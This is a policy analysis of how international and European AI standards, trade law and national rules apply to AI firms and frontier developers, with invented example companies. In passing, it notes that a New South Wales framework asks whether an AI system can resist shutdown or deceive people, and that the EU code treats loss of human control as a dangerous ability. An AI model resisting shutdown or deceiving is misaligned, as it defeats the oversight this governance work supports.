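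Europe could have started from the international text. Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* that ISO and the IEC have agreements giving their work priority when European bodies write harmonised standards. But the Commission wanted to keep control of politically sensitive rules. By its own account, it intervened to an exceptional degree and joined working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights.

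The European committee is therefore writing separate standards. One, prEN 18286, covers quality management and adds requirements that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, such as procedures for reporting serious incidents to European authorities. Others cover risk management, data quality, bias, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed it, and in October 2025 the European bodies approved exceptional measures to finish the most important ones by the end of 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the standards meant to explain how.

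The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under its first version, the high-risk duties would start once the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament chose fixed dates instead. The duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The delay gives Quayside sixteen more months, but it still has to do most of the work.

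| Subject | What Quayside has from ISO/IEC 42001 | What it must still do for Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A risk assessment against its own criteria | Reduce risks to applicants as far as is technically feasible, and test the result |
| Data | Checks on its training data | Show that the data suit applicants in Germany |
| Documents | Policies and records for the company | Write a technical file on this product and keep it for ten years |
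| Design | A procedure for human review | Build in automatic logs and a way for recruiters to override a ranking |
| Instructions | Documentation for users | State the software's accuracy and its limits |
| After the sale | A plan for telling customers about incidents | Monitor the software in use and report serious incidents to the authorities |
| Conformity | An auditor's certificate for its management system | Assess the product, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark, the EU's product label |
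| Presence in Europe | None | Appoint a representative in the EU and enter the software in an EU database |

Quayside can do the assessment itself, since the Act does not require an outside assessor for recruitment software. Its certificate is still useful, because the procedures behind it will produce much of the evidence for the technical file. But Quayside has to persuade the regulator that this evidence is enough. Once the Commission lists the European standards, Quayside could follow those, and a regulator who disagreed would have to show that it had not complied. For a company of its size, the maximum fine for breaking these duties is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

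Some biometric systems do need an outside assessor. Under the Act, an assessor based outside Europe can do that work only if the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country, so accreditation in Singapore is not enough. The language model behind Quayside's email tool is covered by separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the model's developer.

### Whether any of this has cut costs or increased trade

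The main promised benefit was lower costs. ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reported in 2023 that the first crosswalk would reduce companies' compliance costs. When IMDA released the generative AI crosswalk in 2025, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it would help businesses meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. But both frameworks are voluntary, so businesses had few obligations to meet, and neither IMDA nor NIST appears to have published an estimate of the savings.

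Quayside's auditors cost between S$42,000 and S$63,000 over three years. If a Canadian customer accepts the Singapore certificate, Quayside avoids paying that again. A crosswalk saves much less, because it spares staff some hours of comparing documents but they still have to check the loose matches themselves.

*Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that organisations that filed Hiroshima reports found several internal benefits. These organisations took part voluntarily and were describing their own experience, and internal benefits are not evidence of sales abroad.

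Older standards offer better evidence on trade. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers* (2009) that countries with more ISO 9000 quality certificates exported more. The link was strongest for developing countries selling to rich ones, where buyers know least about their suppliers. Quayside may gain in the same way in Tokyo or Toronto, where private customers can decide how much to rely on a certificate. But the retailer in Munich can't exempt Quayside from the AI Act, however much it trusts the auditor.

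## 2025 to 2026: Who controls rules written in international committees

The European Commission could turn down ISO/IEC 42001 and ask its own committee for something stricter because companies like Quayside want to sell in Europe whatever its rules. Hennessy and Mügge report that European experts objected to the international text because it treats risk as a matter of an organisation's operations, while the AI Act is about people's health, safety and rights. Some of those experts are now also trying to amend the international standard. Singapore or Australia would struggle to do either alone, so who controls the international committee matters more to them.

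Critics of relying on standards say it gives law-making to people whom no parliament appoints. Hennessy and Mügge describe the standards bodies as private organisations with little democratic or judicial oversight that end up dealing with questions such as how much bias is acceptable in a machine's decisions. Supporters reply that a small country will live under somebody else's rules anyway, and that it at least has a vote in SC 42, unlike in Washington, Brussels or Beijing. The Digital Governance Council, which wrote Canada's 2019 standard under its former name, the CIO Strategy Council, calls rules "the architecture of sovereignty", though it has an interest in saying this because its business is writing standards.

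Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different stages. The vote matters while the committee is drafting, and Parliament's control depends on what it does with the finished text.

### Who does the drafting

SC 42 had 51 participating members in November 2025 and 82 standards published or in progress. National bodies vote on the drafts, but experts write them, and their employers usually pay for their time. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) notes that ISO and the IEC publish participation figures by country, not by employer. An American company with specialists in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could pay for them to join five national delegations.

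Nobody outside the committee can therefore say what share of SC 42's experts work for industry. The nearest figure is for its European counterpart. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 55 per cent of the 143 members it counted there worked for companies or consultancies. Other interests have no guaranteed way into the international committees, because the countries on each committee decide which liaison organisations to admit. According to Hennessy and Mügge, some ISO and IEC committees have refused requests from the European Trade Union Confederation and a small-business association to take part in this way.

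Chinese participation is large and well organised. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reported that China had registered more than 1,000 experts in SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, and its subcommittees, and held 34 leadership posts there. China and Japan were among the six countries with experts in every working group, but Australia, Canada and Singapore were not. SESEC (2026) reported that China's mirror committee for SC 42 drew over 400 people to its second "Standards Week" of the year in December 2025, far more than were expected at SC 42's own plenary in Singapore four months later.

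There is little evidence that China controls the results, though numbers like these have alarmed Western governments. The United States Studies Centre found that Chinese leadership posts across ISO grew from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, yet OECD members still held 84 per cent of all such posts. A 2022 study commissioned by the US government found that China's effective influence had grown very little despite its greater activity. At the telecommunications arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), by contrast, Chinese companies' share of contributions rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021, and members complained of many poor proposals. A middle power worried about Chinese influence therefore has a reason to prefer ISO to the ITU.

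American influence is less visible in these counts. The number of American leadership posts at ISO has fallen, but ANSI holds the secretariats of JTC 1 and SC 42, and experts from American companies can sit on other countries' delegations.

Middle powers have lost and gained posts within SC 42. A Canadian used to convene the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001. In October 2024 SC 42 gave that post to an Irish expert for 2025 to 2027, reappointed another Irish expert to lead the group on trustworthiness, and kept a Japanese convenor for the group on use cases (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Irish experts now lead two of the five main groups, though Ireland has only about five million people. Project editors also have influence because they choose the wording that the group debates, though they can't overrule the group. At the same meeting, Filip (2024), in *Opening Plenary Report, Versailles,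 October 2024*, recorded that a Canadian had taken over a preliminary project from a Japanese editor. Another Japanese expert was already leading a project on how to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

### What a seat costs

Suppose Carrick Triage, the invented Adelaide firm, wants ISO/IEC 42001 to require companies to tell patients about serious incidents. The current control covers only users, which for Carrick means hospitals. Carrick's chief engineer joins the Australian mirror committee and persuades it to nominate her to the working group. Each year she travels to two meetings, at A$6,000 each, and spends 36 working days on meetings and drafts, at A$1,000 a day. Carrick therefore spends A$48,000 a year, or A$144,000 over a three-year revision. A frontier developer would hardly notice that expense, but it is large for a firm with forty staff.

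An Australian expert whose employer funds her work on a standard gets only a hearing. Working group experts take part in a personal capacity, so she can't announce Australia's position and expect others to give way. She has to persuade experts from other countries, including some whose employers would have to send the notices. If she fails, Standards Australia can still submit the same change as a national comment.

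Public money covers some of these costs. GrantConnect (2020), the Australian government's grants register, lists A$12.7 million for Standards Australia's international work from September 2020 to December 2024. That is about A$3 million a year, enough to support roughly sixty people on the terms above, but it had to cover every field from plumbing to medical devices.

Canada's 2021 budget gave the Standards Council of Canada C$8.6 million over five years specifically for AI standards, and the government promised in June 2026 to renew the funding, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program*. Most other Canadian standards work still has to compete for modest sums. The Standards Council of Canada (2025) takes part in 417 ISO and IEC committees and holds 244 leadership posts. Its travel for operations, stakeholders, internal governance and training cost about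 C$2.7 million in the year to March 2025, according to its *Annual Report on Travel, Hospitality and Conference Expenditures*. Even if all of that had gone to committee work, it would come to about C$6,400 per committee.

Neither Singapore nor Japan appears to publish a separate figure. Singapore, now a participating member, relies on people with other jobs. According to IMDA, the co-chairs of its AI standards committee are the head of cyber at KPMG Singapore and a director of AI Singapore, the national AI programme.

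The money buys a seat but does not guarantee the most relevant expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says that a government's AI safety institute can only advise the national standards body or seek a nomination for one of its own experts. It adds that most of SC 42's members know less about AI than the institutes do. Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore could each fix that on its own.

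### When a middle power's text became the international one

The clearest example of a middle power shaping these texts is older than SC 42. In 1995 Australia and New Zealand published AS/NZS 4360, a standard for managing risk in any organisation. When ISO later decided to write its own, an Australian, Kevin Knight, chaired the working group, which used the Australian and New Zealand text as its first draft. ISO published the result in 2009 as ISO 31000. SC 42's guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, is built on ISO 31000, so its method can be traced back to the Australian and New Zealand standard.

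Much the same happened with the governance of information technology. Standards Australia's AS 8015, from 2005, went through the fast track and became ISO/IEC 38500 in 2008. ISO/IEC 38507, the guidance for boards on AI, builds on that standard.

In both cases Australia had a usable text before other countries did. It did not have to win an argument against the United States or China, and neither standard was the kind that governments fight over. Australia also gave up some control over its risk standard, because it replaced its own version with ISO's and now shares decisions on future revisions.

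Singapore is attempting something similar with ISO/IEC 42119-8, its proposed standard for testing generative AI, which Enterprise Singapore describes as the first international standard of its kind. Singapore brought the committee a tested kit and a method, and it is too early to tell how much of either the committee will keep. Even if other members accept the method but remove whatever is particular to Singapore, the country will have decided what the committee worked on.

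### What trade law requires

A country that loses the argument in SC 42 can still write its own rule, but Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. These are compulsory rules about a product's characteristics or how it is made. Governments are exempt if the standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" means of achieving a legitimate aim. Possible reasons include climate, geography and technological problems, and legitimate aims include national security, preventing deception, and protecting health and safety.

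A bedside monitor might use AI to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a standard published by ISO and the IEC required such monitors to detect 80 per cent of cases but Australia required 90 per cent, a Japanese manufacturer whose monitor detected 85 per cent could ask its government to complain.

Japan would have to prove that the 80 per cent standard is an effective and appropriate way to achieve Australia's aim. Australia would answer that it aims to protect patients to a higher level, which the agreement allows it to choose, and that a monitor that misses one case in five cannot do that. Japan could still argue that the Australian rule restricts trade more than necessary, or that Australia applies it more strictly to imports than to local monitors. If Australia's only reason for the rule were to help an Australian manufacturer, it would probably lose.

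If Australia had adopted the 80 per cent standard, it could have defended its regulation much more easily. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues one of the listed aims and follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and Japan would have had to overcome that presumption.

The same law has protected small exporters from restrictions in large markets. The European Union once reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard let sellers use it for others with a qualifier such as the country of origin. Peru, which exports a different species, complained. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Peru bore the burden of proof and had met it. A middle power that helps write an international standard can later use it against bigger countries, including one that has outvoted it.

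Whether a document counts as an international standard also depends on who wrote it. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat a scheme as an international standard because its membership was not open to every WTO member. A private consortium of American AI companies would face the same difficulty if it sought this status for its own document.

These rules constrain AI regulation less than they seem to. They cover goods such as the monitor, but many companies reach AI models over the internet, and trade in services comes under a different agreement with looser language on standards. ISO/IEC 42001 also specifies how an organisation must run itself, so a law requiring developers to follow it may not be a technical regulation. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities, so a government that sets one does not contradict it. Where no relevant international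 standard exists, the rules on goods still require a government to notify other members of a measure that could significantly affect trade and let them comment, with a quicker procedure for urgent safety or security problems.

Enforcement is weaker than it was at the time of Peru's case. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore have joined a substitute arbitration arrangement with the EU and China, but the United States has not. An American government that disliked an Australian AI rule could threaten tariffs instead of bringing a WTO case, and a legal presumption would then give Australia little protection.

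### Naming a standard in a law

Suppose Australia made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory for medical triage software. Parliament would keep or lose control of the rule depending on one drafting choice.

| How the regulation names the standard | When the committee revises it | Carrick's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A dated edition, such as 2023 | The legal duty stays the same until the government amends the regulation | Auditors move to the new edition, so Carrick may have to satisfy both |
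| The edition in force from time to time | The duty changes when the new edition appears | Carrick must meet requirements that no Australian minister or member of parliament approved |
| An official list of accepted editions | The duty changes when the regulator updates the list | Carrick waits while the regulator decides |

ISO and the IEC revised ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, in 2022, and certificates for the previous edition stopped being valid in October 2025. A regulation that still named the old edition would then have required a certification that accredited auditors no longer offered.

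Australian law leans towards fixed references. Under the Legislation Act 2003, a regulation can normally adopt an outside document only as it stood at a particular time, unless parliament has allowed otherwise in the parent Act. Either house can also strike down a new regulation soon after the government tables it. If the regulation automatically follows the latest version of a standard, that check applies only to the original regulation, not to the committee's later revisions. Canada's federal law has let regulators choose either form since 2015.

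The critics are therefore right about automatic references but mostly wrong about fixed ones. A parliament that names a dated edition of a standard, or leaves the choice to a regulator it can question, decides for itself whether a revision takes effect. This requires regular work by officials who understand the subject. A regulator with nobody who can tell whether a revision weakens a safeguard will approve whatever arrives, and its formal control will mean little.

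The ICC argues that by referring to standards, governments can avoid writing technical requirements that raise the cost of bringing products to market. This is a fair argument for using a standard, but it applies equally to all three rows of the table.

### Paying to read the rules

ISO sells its standards, and national bodies sell their own editions. According to the consultancy Mesopartner, whose figures are a few years old, sales made up 16 per cent of ISO's revenue and royalties from national members another 30 per cent. Making the standards free would therefore remove almost half of ISO's income unless governments or companies replaced it.

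Charging for a document that people must obey is awkward, and it also causes problems for researchers. *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights* (Tripathi, 2025), a master's thesis, relied on existing material partly because many of the technical documents were closed or expensive.

In March 2024, the European Court of Justice ruled on public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for copies of four such standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and a lower court agreed with it. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires, so the public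 interest in disclosure outweighed the commercial interests.

The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards. Its ruling covers only harmonised standards, so nobody can use it to demand a free copy of ISO/IEC 42001. But Hennessy and Mügge count about twenty SC 42 projects that overlap with the European committee's programme and are marked as contributing to harmonised standards. If Europe adopts those texts, the European public may gain a right to read documents that a company in Adelaide has to buy.

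Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled the other way on ownership in 2018, holding that the Canadian Standards Association kept its copyright in the national electrical code even though laws had adopted it. Federal law requires regulators to ensure that any document they refer to is accessible, and nobody can be convicted of breaking a rule in a document that was not. A document on sale at a reasonable price can still count as accessible.

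Australia's 2026–27 budget funded free, read-only online access to selected standards named in federal, state and territory law. Standards Australia's *Register your interest* (2026) was still inviting people to sign up for the future service in August. SamSearch's *Australian Government Allocates $42.7M for Free Access to Standards* estimates that small firms could save up to A$1,600 a year. The scheme concentrates on fields such as construction, farming and workplace safety. A purely voluntary AI standard would not qualify, so Carrick would get free access to ISO/IEC 42001 only if a law required it to comply and the government then selected that standard.

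### Sovereignty becomes a political argument

In 2024 these questions mostly interested specialists. That year *Collaborative AI Governance*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposed that Britain and Canada lead a coalition of "middle economies" to set AI standards. By 2026 prime ministers were making similar arguments much more bluntly.

Carney (2026), Canada's prime minister, told middle powers in *Davos 2026*, his January address to the World Economic Forum, that the old rules-based order was not coming back. He argued that great powers could act alone, but that countries negotiating with them one at a time would accept whatever they offered: "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He called for coalitions that vary by issue and said that shared standards reduce fragmentation. He added that Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it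 would not have to "choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (giant cloud companies).

Carney's argument was not about SC 42 and supports it only in part. A bloc of middle powers that coordinated its comments and votes could block a draft, which none of them can do alone. But SC 42 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as like-minded democracies, and it decides by consensus among all its members. Carney also listed the WTO among the institutions under threat. If he is right, the trade rules that give international standards much of their legal value are weakening.

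*Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a narrower version of the idea. It argues that a Canadian company that already meets European or South Korean rules has in practice demonstrated the values Canada cares about, so Canada should build ways to recognise that compliance. This would save companies money, but Canada would also rely on rules made in Brussels and Seoul, where it has no vote.

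In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, argued for legislation on grounds of sovereignty. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, he warned against "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". He was talking about foreign companies. He did not criticise international standards, and he promised to consult trading partners and learn from other countries.

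Albanese offered a rival account of how a middle power gains influence. He cited Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which critics had called impossible, and said that more than 20 countries had since introduced their own age limits or were doing so. On this view, Australia should legislate first and let others copy it. The 1995 risk standard spread in a similar way, although Australia put it through a committee, while other parliaments took up the age limit directly. But other governments could copy the age limit without Australia's agreement, and nothing obliges them to keep their versions compatible.

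Corrs Chambers Westgarth read the speech as being about a dependence that standards committees cannot fix. Australian hospitals, banks and defence agencies use models subject to foreign law, including the American export rules that govern access to the most capable ones. The firm warned that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw that access, leaving Australia with little or no recourse. Australia's votes in SC 42 would give it no say in that decision.

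## 2024 to 2026: How far standards reach frontier developers

Several of the companies that Australia depends on have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without any government requiring it. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and IBM among the certificate holders. Alibaba's cloud business and Huawei also have certificates. Frontier developers are therefore using a standard that Canada, Japan and Australia helped to write. It has much less effect on what they build, because it has no specific requirements about the abilities that make their models dangerous.

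### What each certificate covers

A certificate applies only to a stated scope, so auditors may have examined very different things at two companies that both advertise one.

| Company | Date | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | August 2024 | The company's AI management system |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | The company's AI management system |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
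| Microsoft | July 2025 | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| Huawei | March 2026 | AI work from data collection and model training to operation |
| Google | | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| OpenAI | | Consumer and business products and models |

OpenAI claims one of the broadest certification scopes. Its *Security & privacy* lists the company's models as well as its products, and its roles as both a producer that builds AI and a provider that supplies it. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists two business platforms and a chat app, but does not mention how Google trains the models behind them. Microsoft has a certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models, a catalogue that includes models other companies trained.

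The auditors come from several countries. Anthropic (2025) got its certificate from Schellman, a firm accredited by the American board ANAB. CQC (2024), a Chinese certification body, issued Alibaba's certificate, and SGS (2026), a Swiss testing company, audited Huawei.

Carrick Triage, the invented Adelaide firm, rents its model from an American developer. To find out whether an auditor looked at how that model was trained, Carrick needs the scope statement, and developers don't always make this easy to check. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of its enterprise products fall under three other audit programmes, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are missing from CEPA's list, though they may still have certificates.

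CEPA's explanation for the certificates is commercial: they reassure nervous corporate customers that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI.

Large developers seem to find the audits easy. Microsoft 365 Copilot passed two in a row with no nonconformities and no suggested improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*. This could mean that Microsoft manages the product well, or that the standard contains little that a company with thousands of compliance staff could fail.

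### What a developer must do about a dangerous ability

ISO/IEC 42001 would let a developer's managers accept the risk and release a new model even if tests showed that the model could help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus that the graduate could not have made alone.

Some developers have gone further in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's announcement of its certificate lists its Responsible Scaling Policy as separate work. The version of that policy then in force named abilities of this kind as thresholds that would require the company to strengthen its safeguards. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta promised to publish frameworks with similar thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

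These promises are much closer to what a government would want than anything in the ISO standard. But each company sets its own thresholds, can change them, and decides which tests count. No regulator could penalise a company for breaking its promises.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, contains more external rules. Schwab and colleagues call its safety chapter the most detailed set of duties for model developers in their sample.

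| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Developers' own frameworks | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Names none | The company chooses | Include help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and loss of human control |
| Tests | The company chooses | The company chooses | Include "human uplift" tests, which measure what a model adds to a person's existing abilities |
| Stopping | No condition | When the company decides that it has crossed its own threshold | A duty not to proceed in some cases involving loss of control |
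| Outside check | Yearly audit of processes | Varies, by agreement | The European AI Office supervises compliance with the underlying law |

The virus example requires an uplift test. Schwab and colleagues found such tests in only two of the documents they studied, one of which was the British safety institute's account of its own methods.

The code binds only the companies that sign it, and the EU's 2026 amendments removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to companies that haven't signed. The AI Act itself is binding. It requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can fine them, but it lets them do the testing themselves.

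California also passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents. Many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them in ways that Australia and Canada can't.

The ISO standard could still help enforce these frameworks. If a developer wrote its thresholds into the risk criteria that clause 6 requires, an auditor could object when the developer ignored them. A government could ask for this when it buys AI, but the developer would still choose the thresholds.

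### What twenty governments require

Schwab and colleagues tried to count the governments outside the United States and China that have placed duties on frontier AI developers. They covered nineteen countries and territories, plus the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators.

The review covered 101 documents that either defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or contained rules about risks specific to that technology. The researchers searched each one for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions. They also recorded 205 absences, where a completed search had found nothing, whereas ordinary trackers don't distinguish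 a government that has no rule from one that nobody has checked.

Language models helped with 471 of the 587 records. A researcher checked each of these against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

Eighty-five of the provisions (22 per cent) were in binding law, including 26 in the EU and 18 in Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

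The gap is widest for testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and only four of those required an evaluation. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. On either reading, Australia, Singapore, Canada and Japan impose no such duty.

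The table shows the strongest document each of the four has on each subject. "General" means the document covers AI across the economy, and "sector" means it covers one field, such as online safety.

| | Systemic risk | Evaluation | Prohibitions and monitoring | Incident reporting | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sector | General | Sector | General | Only in sector laws |
| Singapore | General | General | General | General | Three of 13 documents |
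| Canada | General | General | General | None | Some |
| Japan | General | General | General | General | None |

Japan covers every subject, but only with non-binding provisions. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, their paper underrates Japan, because it classifies documents by legal form. However, foreign developers may feel less pressure to comply.

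Australia has 45 provisions, the most outside the EU. Its one binding duty to assess systemic risk is in the online safety standard, which may not cover a company that only trains models. Thirteen of its 25 evaluation provisions come from the state of New South Wales. State agencies there must use an assessment framework that includes questions about whether an AI system can resist being shut down and whether it deceives people. Those are the right questions about a frontier model, but the agency using the model has to answer them, and it often can't do so without the developer's help.

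Outside the EU, Singapore's AI Verify kit is the only document in the sample that calls for assessing weapons risks before release, and companies use it voluntarily. Canada has a government body that evaluates advanced models but no rule requiring anyone to report serious incidents.

The counts include one record for each section of a document, so a long document can score higher than a strict one. The researchers judged what documents require, not whether anyone complies. They based their categories partly on the EU's own law, which helps explain why the EU covers them most completely. They excluded defence and national security, as well as voluntary codes that give a company no legal credit, which would exclude Canada's 2023 code. The data stop at the end of July 2026, before Australia announced its frontier duties.

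The main result holds despite these limits. The stricter of the 382 provisions mostly apply to companies that use or distribute models. Governments already had power over those companies through banking supervision, online safety law or public purchasing.

### How safety institutes could supply the missing standards

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates advanced AI. Only the European AI Office can act on what it finds, while the others can publish or advise. One way to give their findings more effect is to turn them into standards that regulators and buyers can use.

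*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that institutes suit standards work because they combine technical staff with official standing. It also argues that SC 42 is too slow to do this work alone, because the committee can act only on proposals from its members and ISO typically revises its standards only about every five years. The paper compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier models.

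| Who writes the standard | Strengths and weaknesses | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|
| The signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore | Fast and expert, but with little legitimacy elsewhere | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Middling speed and legitimacy, strong expertise | Plans for responding to incidents |
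| All the members of SC 42 | High legitimacy, but slow and less expert | Shared methods for interpreting what models do |

The Seoul group gives middle powers the most influence. It has only eleven members, and they agree on more than SC 42's members do. It would also set the limits that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks.

A threshold agreed by eleven governments could fail the openness test that the tuna scheme failed at the WTO, and a country that adopted it for imported goods would then lose the legal protection that an ISO text can give. China would also have no part in setting limits meant to apply to Chinese developers. The paper therefore suggests using all three groups at once and relying on the institutes to keep their work consistent.

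The science also limits what standards any group can write. The American standards institute, NIST, listed shared testing practices and incident response plans among the subjects ready for standards, but said that interpretability needed more basic research. Schwab and colleagues found that no prohibition in their sample specified the level of ability at which it would take effect.

Work has started on ISO/IEC 42119-8, the standard on testing methods that Singapore proposed to SC 42, but it would not define what counts as a pass. European bodies published their first standard for the AI Act in July 2026, according to CEPA, but it covers quality controls at companies that supply high-risk systems. At that point, there was no harmonised European standard for general-purpose models.

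### Leicht's case against trying to constrain developers

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, urged AI safety advocates to stop concentrating on global governance and to help middle powers pursue their national interests.

Schwab and colleagues argue that EU institutions keep delaying the AI Act, the leading attempt to regulate developers from outside, and that enforcing it against American companies is politically risky. They also argue that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. European technology rules once spread abroad partly because few politicians paid attention to them, but more politicians do now. Leicht concludes that middle powers should govern how people use AI at home. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these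 countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries have already made this change, since the great majority of their provisions concern the use of AI. That supports Leicht's account of what middle powers do. It is weaker support for the claim that they could do nothing else, because Australia, Singapore, Canada and Japan have not tried to enforce a binding duty against a frontier developer.

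A stronger objection is that some risks are determined before anybody uses the model. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children, an example Schwab and colleagues give, depends on its training data and safety tuning. Australia can punish someone who makes such images, but Carrick cannot retrain the model it rents. The same is true of a model that can help make a virus. Rules about use apply only after someone has misused the model.

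According to Reed's introduction to a podcast interview on the subject, Leicht thinks middle powers should solve this problem by building frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. A group that did this could regulate its own developer directly. But about $125 billion a year is far more than it costs to send a few experts to SC 42, and the countries would have to agree on who controls what they build.

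### Whether one market's rules change a model everywhere

If developers built a single version of each model to meet the strictest rules anywhere, middle powers could benefit from European law without writing their own. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted it especially for large American companies whose systems the AI Act would class as high-risk. That prediction has not yet been properly tested, because the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

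Christoph, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that it will happen for most AI. Europe's data protection law made companies rebuild how they stored and processed personal data, and after that, running a weaker system elsewhere made no economic sense. Much of what the law requires for AI is paperwork. A developer can give a hospital in Munich a full risk file and Carrick a short summary for the same model, and the second set of papers costs almost nothing to produce.

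Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group, takes the opposite view of the EU code for general-purpose models. Iradukunda argues that the code becomes the worldwide minimum for every company that signs it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market is expensive.

The two disagree less than it seems, because Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception if the rules eventually require changes to the model and the EU specifies them early enough. Whether safeguards adopted for Europe also apply elsewhere then depends largely on where a developer puts them. If it trains the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the copy that Carrick uses will refuse as well. If it relies on a separate filter that screens requests, or on checks of customers' identities, it can switch these on in Europe and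 leave them off in Australia.

Tests before release fall somewhere between the two. The developer has to run them only once, and the results apply equally to the model in Australia and in Europe. But Australia has no right to see the results, and if they are worrying, the developer might still release the model there while withholding it from Europe.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, found that the Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. Under experimentalist governance, governments try different approaches and learn from one another instead of following a single market's rules.

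The binding regimes also differ from one another. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations exceeds the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so EU law presumes that it carries systemic risk, but it falls below South Korea's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore define these models by description, so they have no numerical threshold to align with those of other countries.

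### What middle powers can use instead

The most obvious threat is to close the market, but it is also the hardest for a small country to carry out. Australia could ban a model whose developer refused to test it. Australian hospitals and banks would then lose access to the model, while the developer would lose only a fraction of its sales.

The research organisation Forethought thinks middle powers have real economic leverage, but wants them to use it to secure access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. It is difficult to use the same leverage for both purposes, because a government asking for guaranteed supply is badly placed to threaten a ban. Acting together would help, especially alongside the EU, whose AI Office can already restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Iradukunda suggests that other countries record serious incidents using the code's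 categories and send the records to the Office. This would give them some influence over enforcement, though the Office has too few staff for its own work and would set the priorities.

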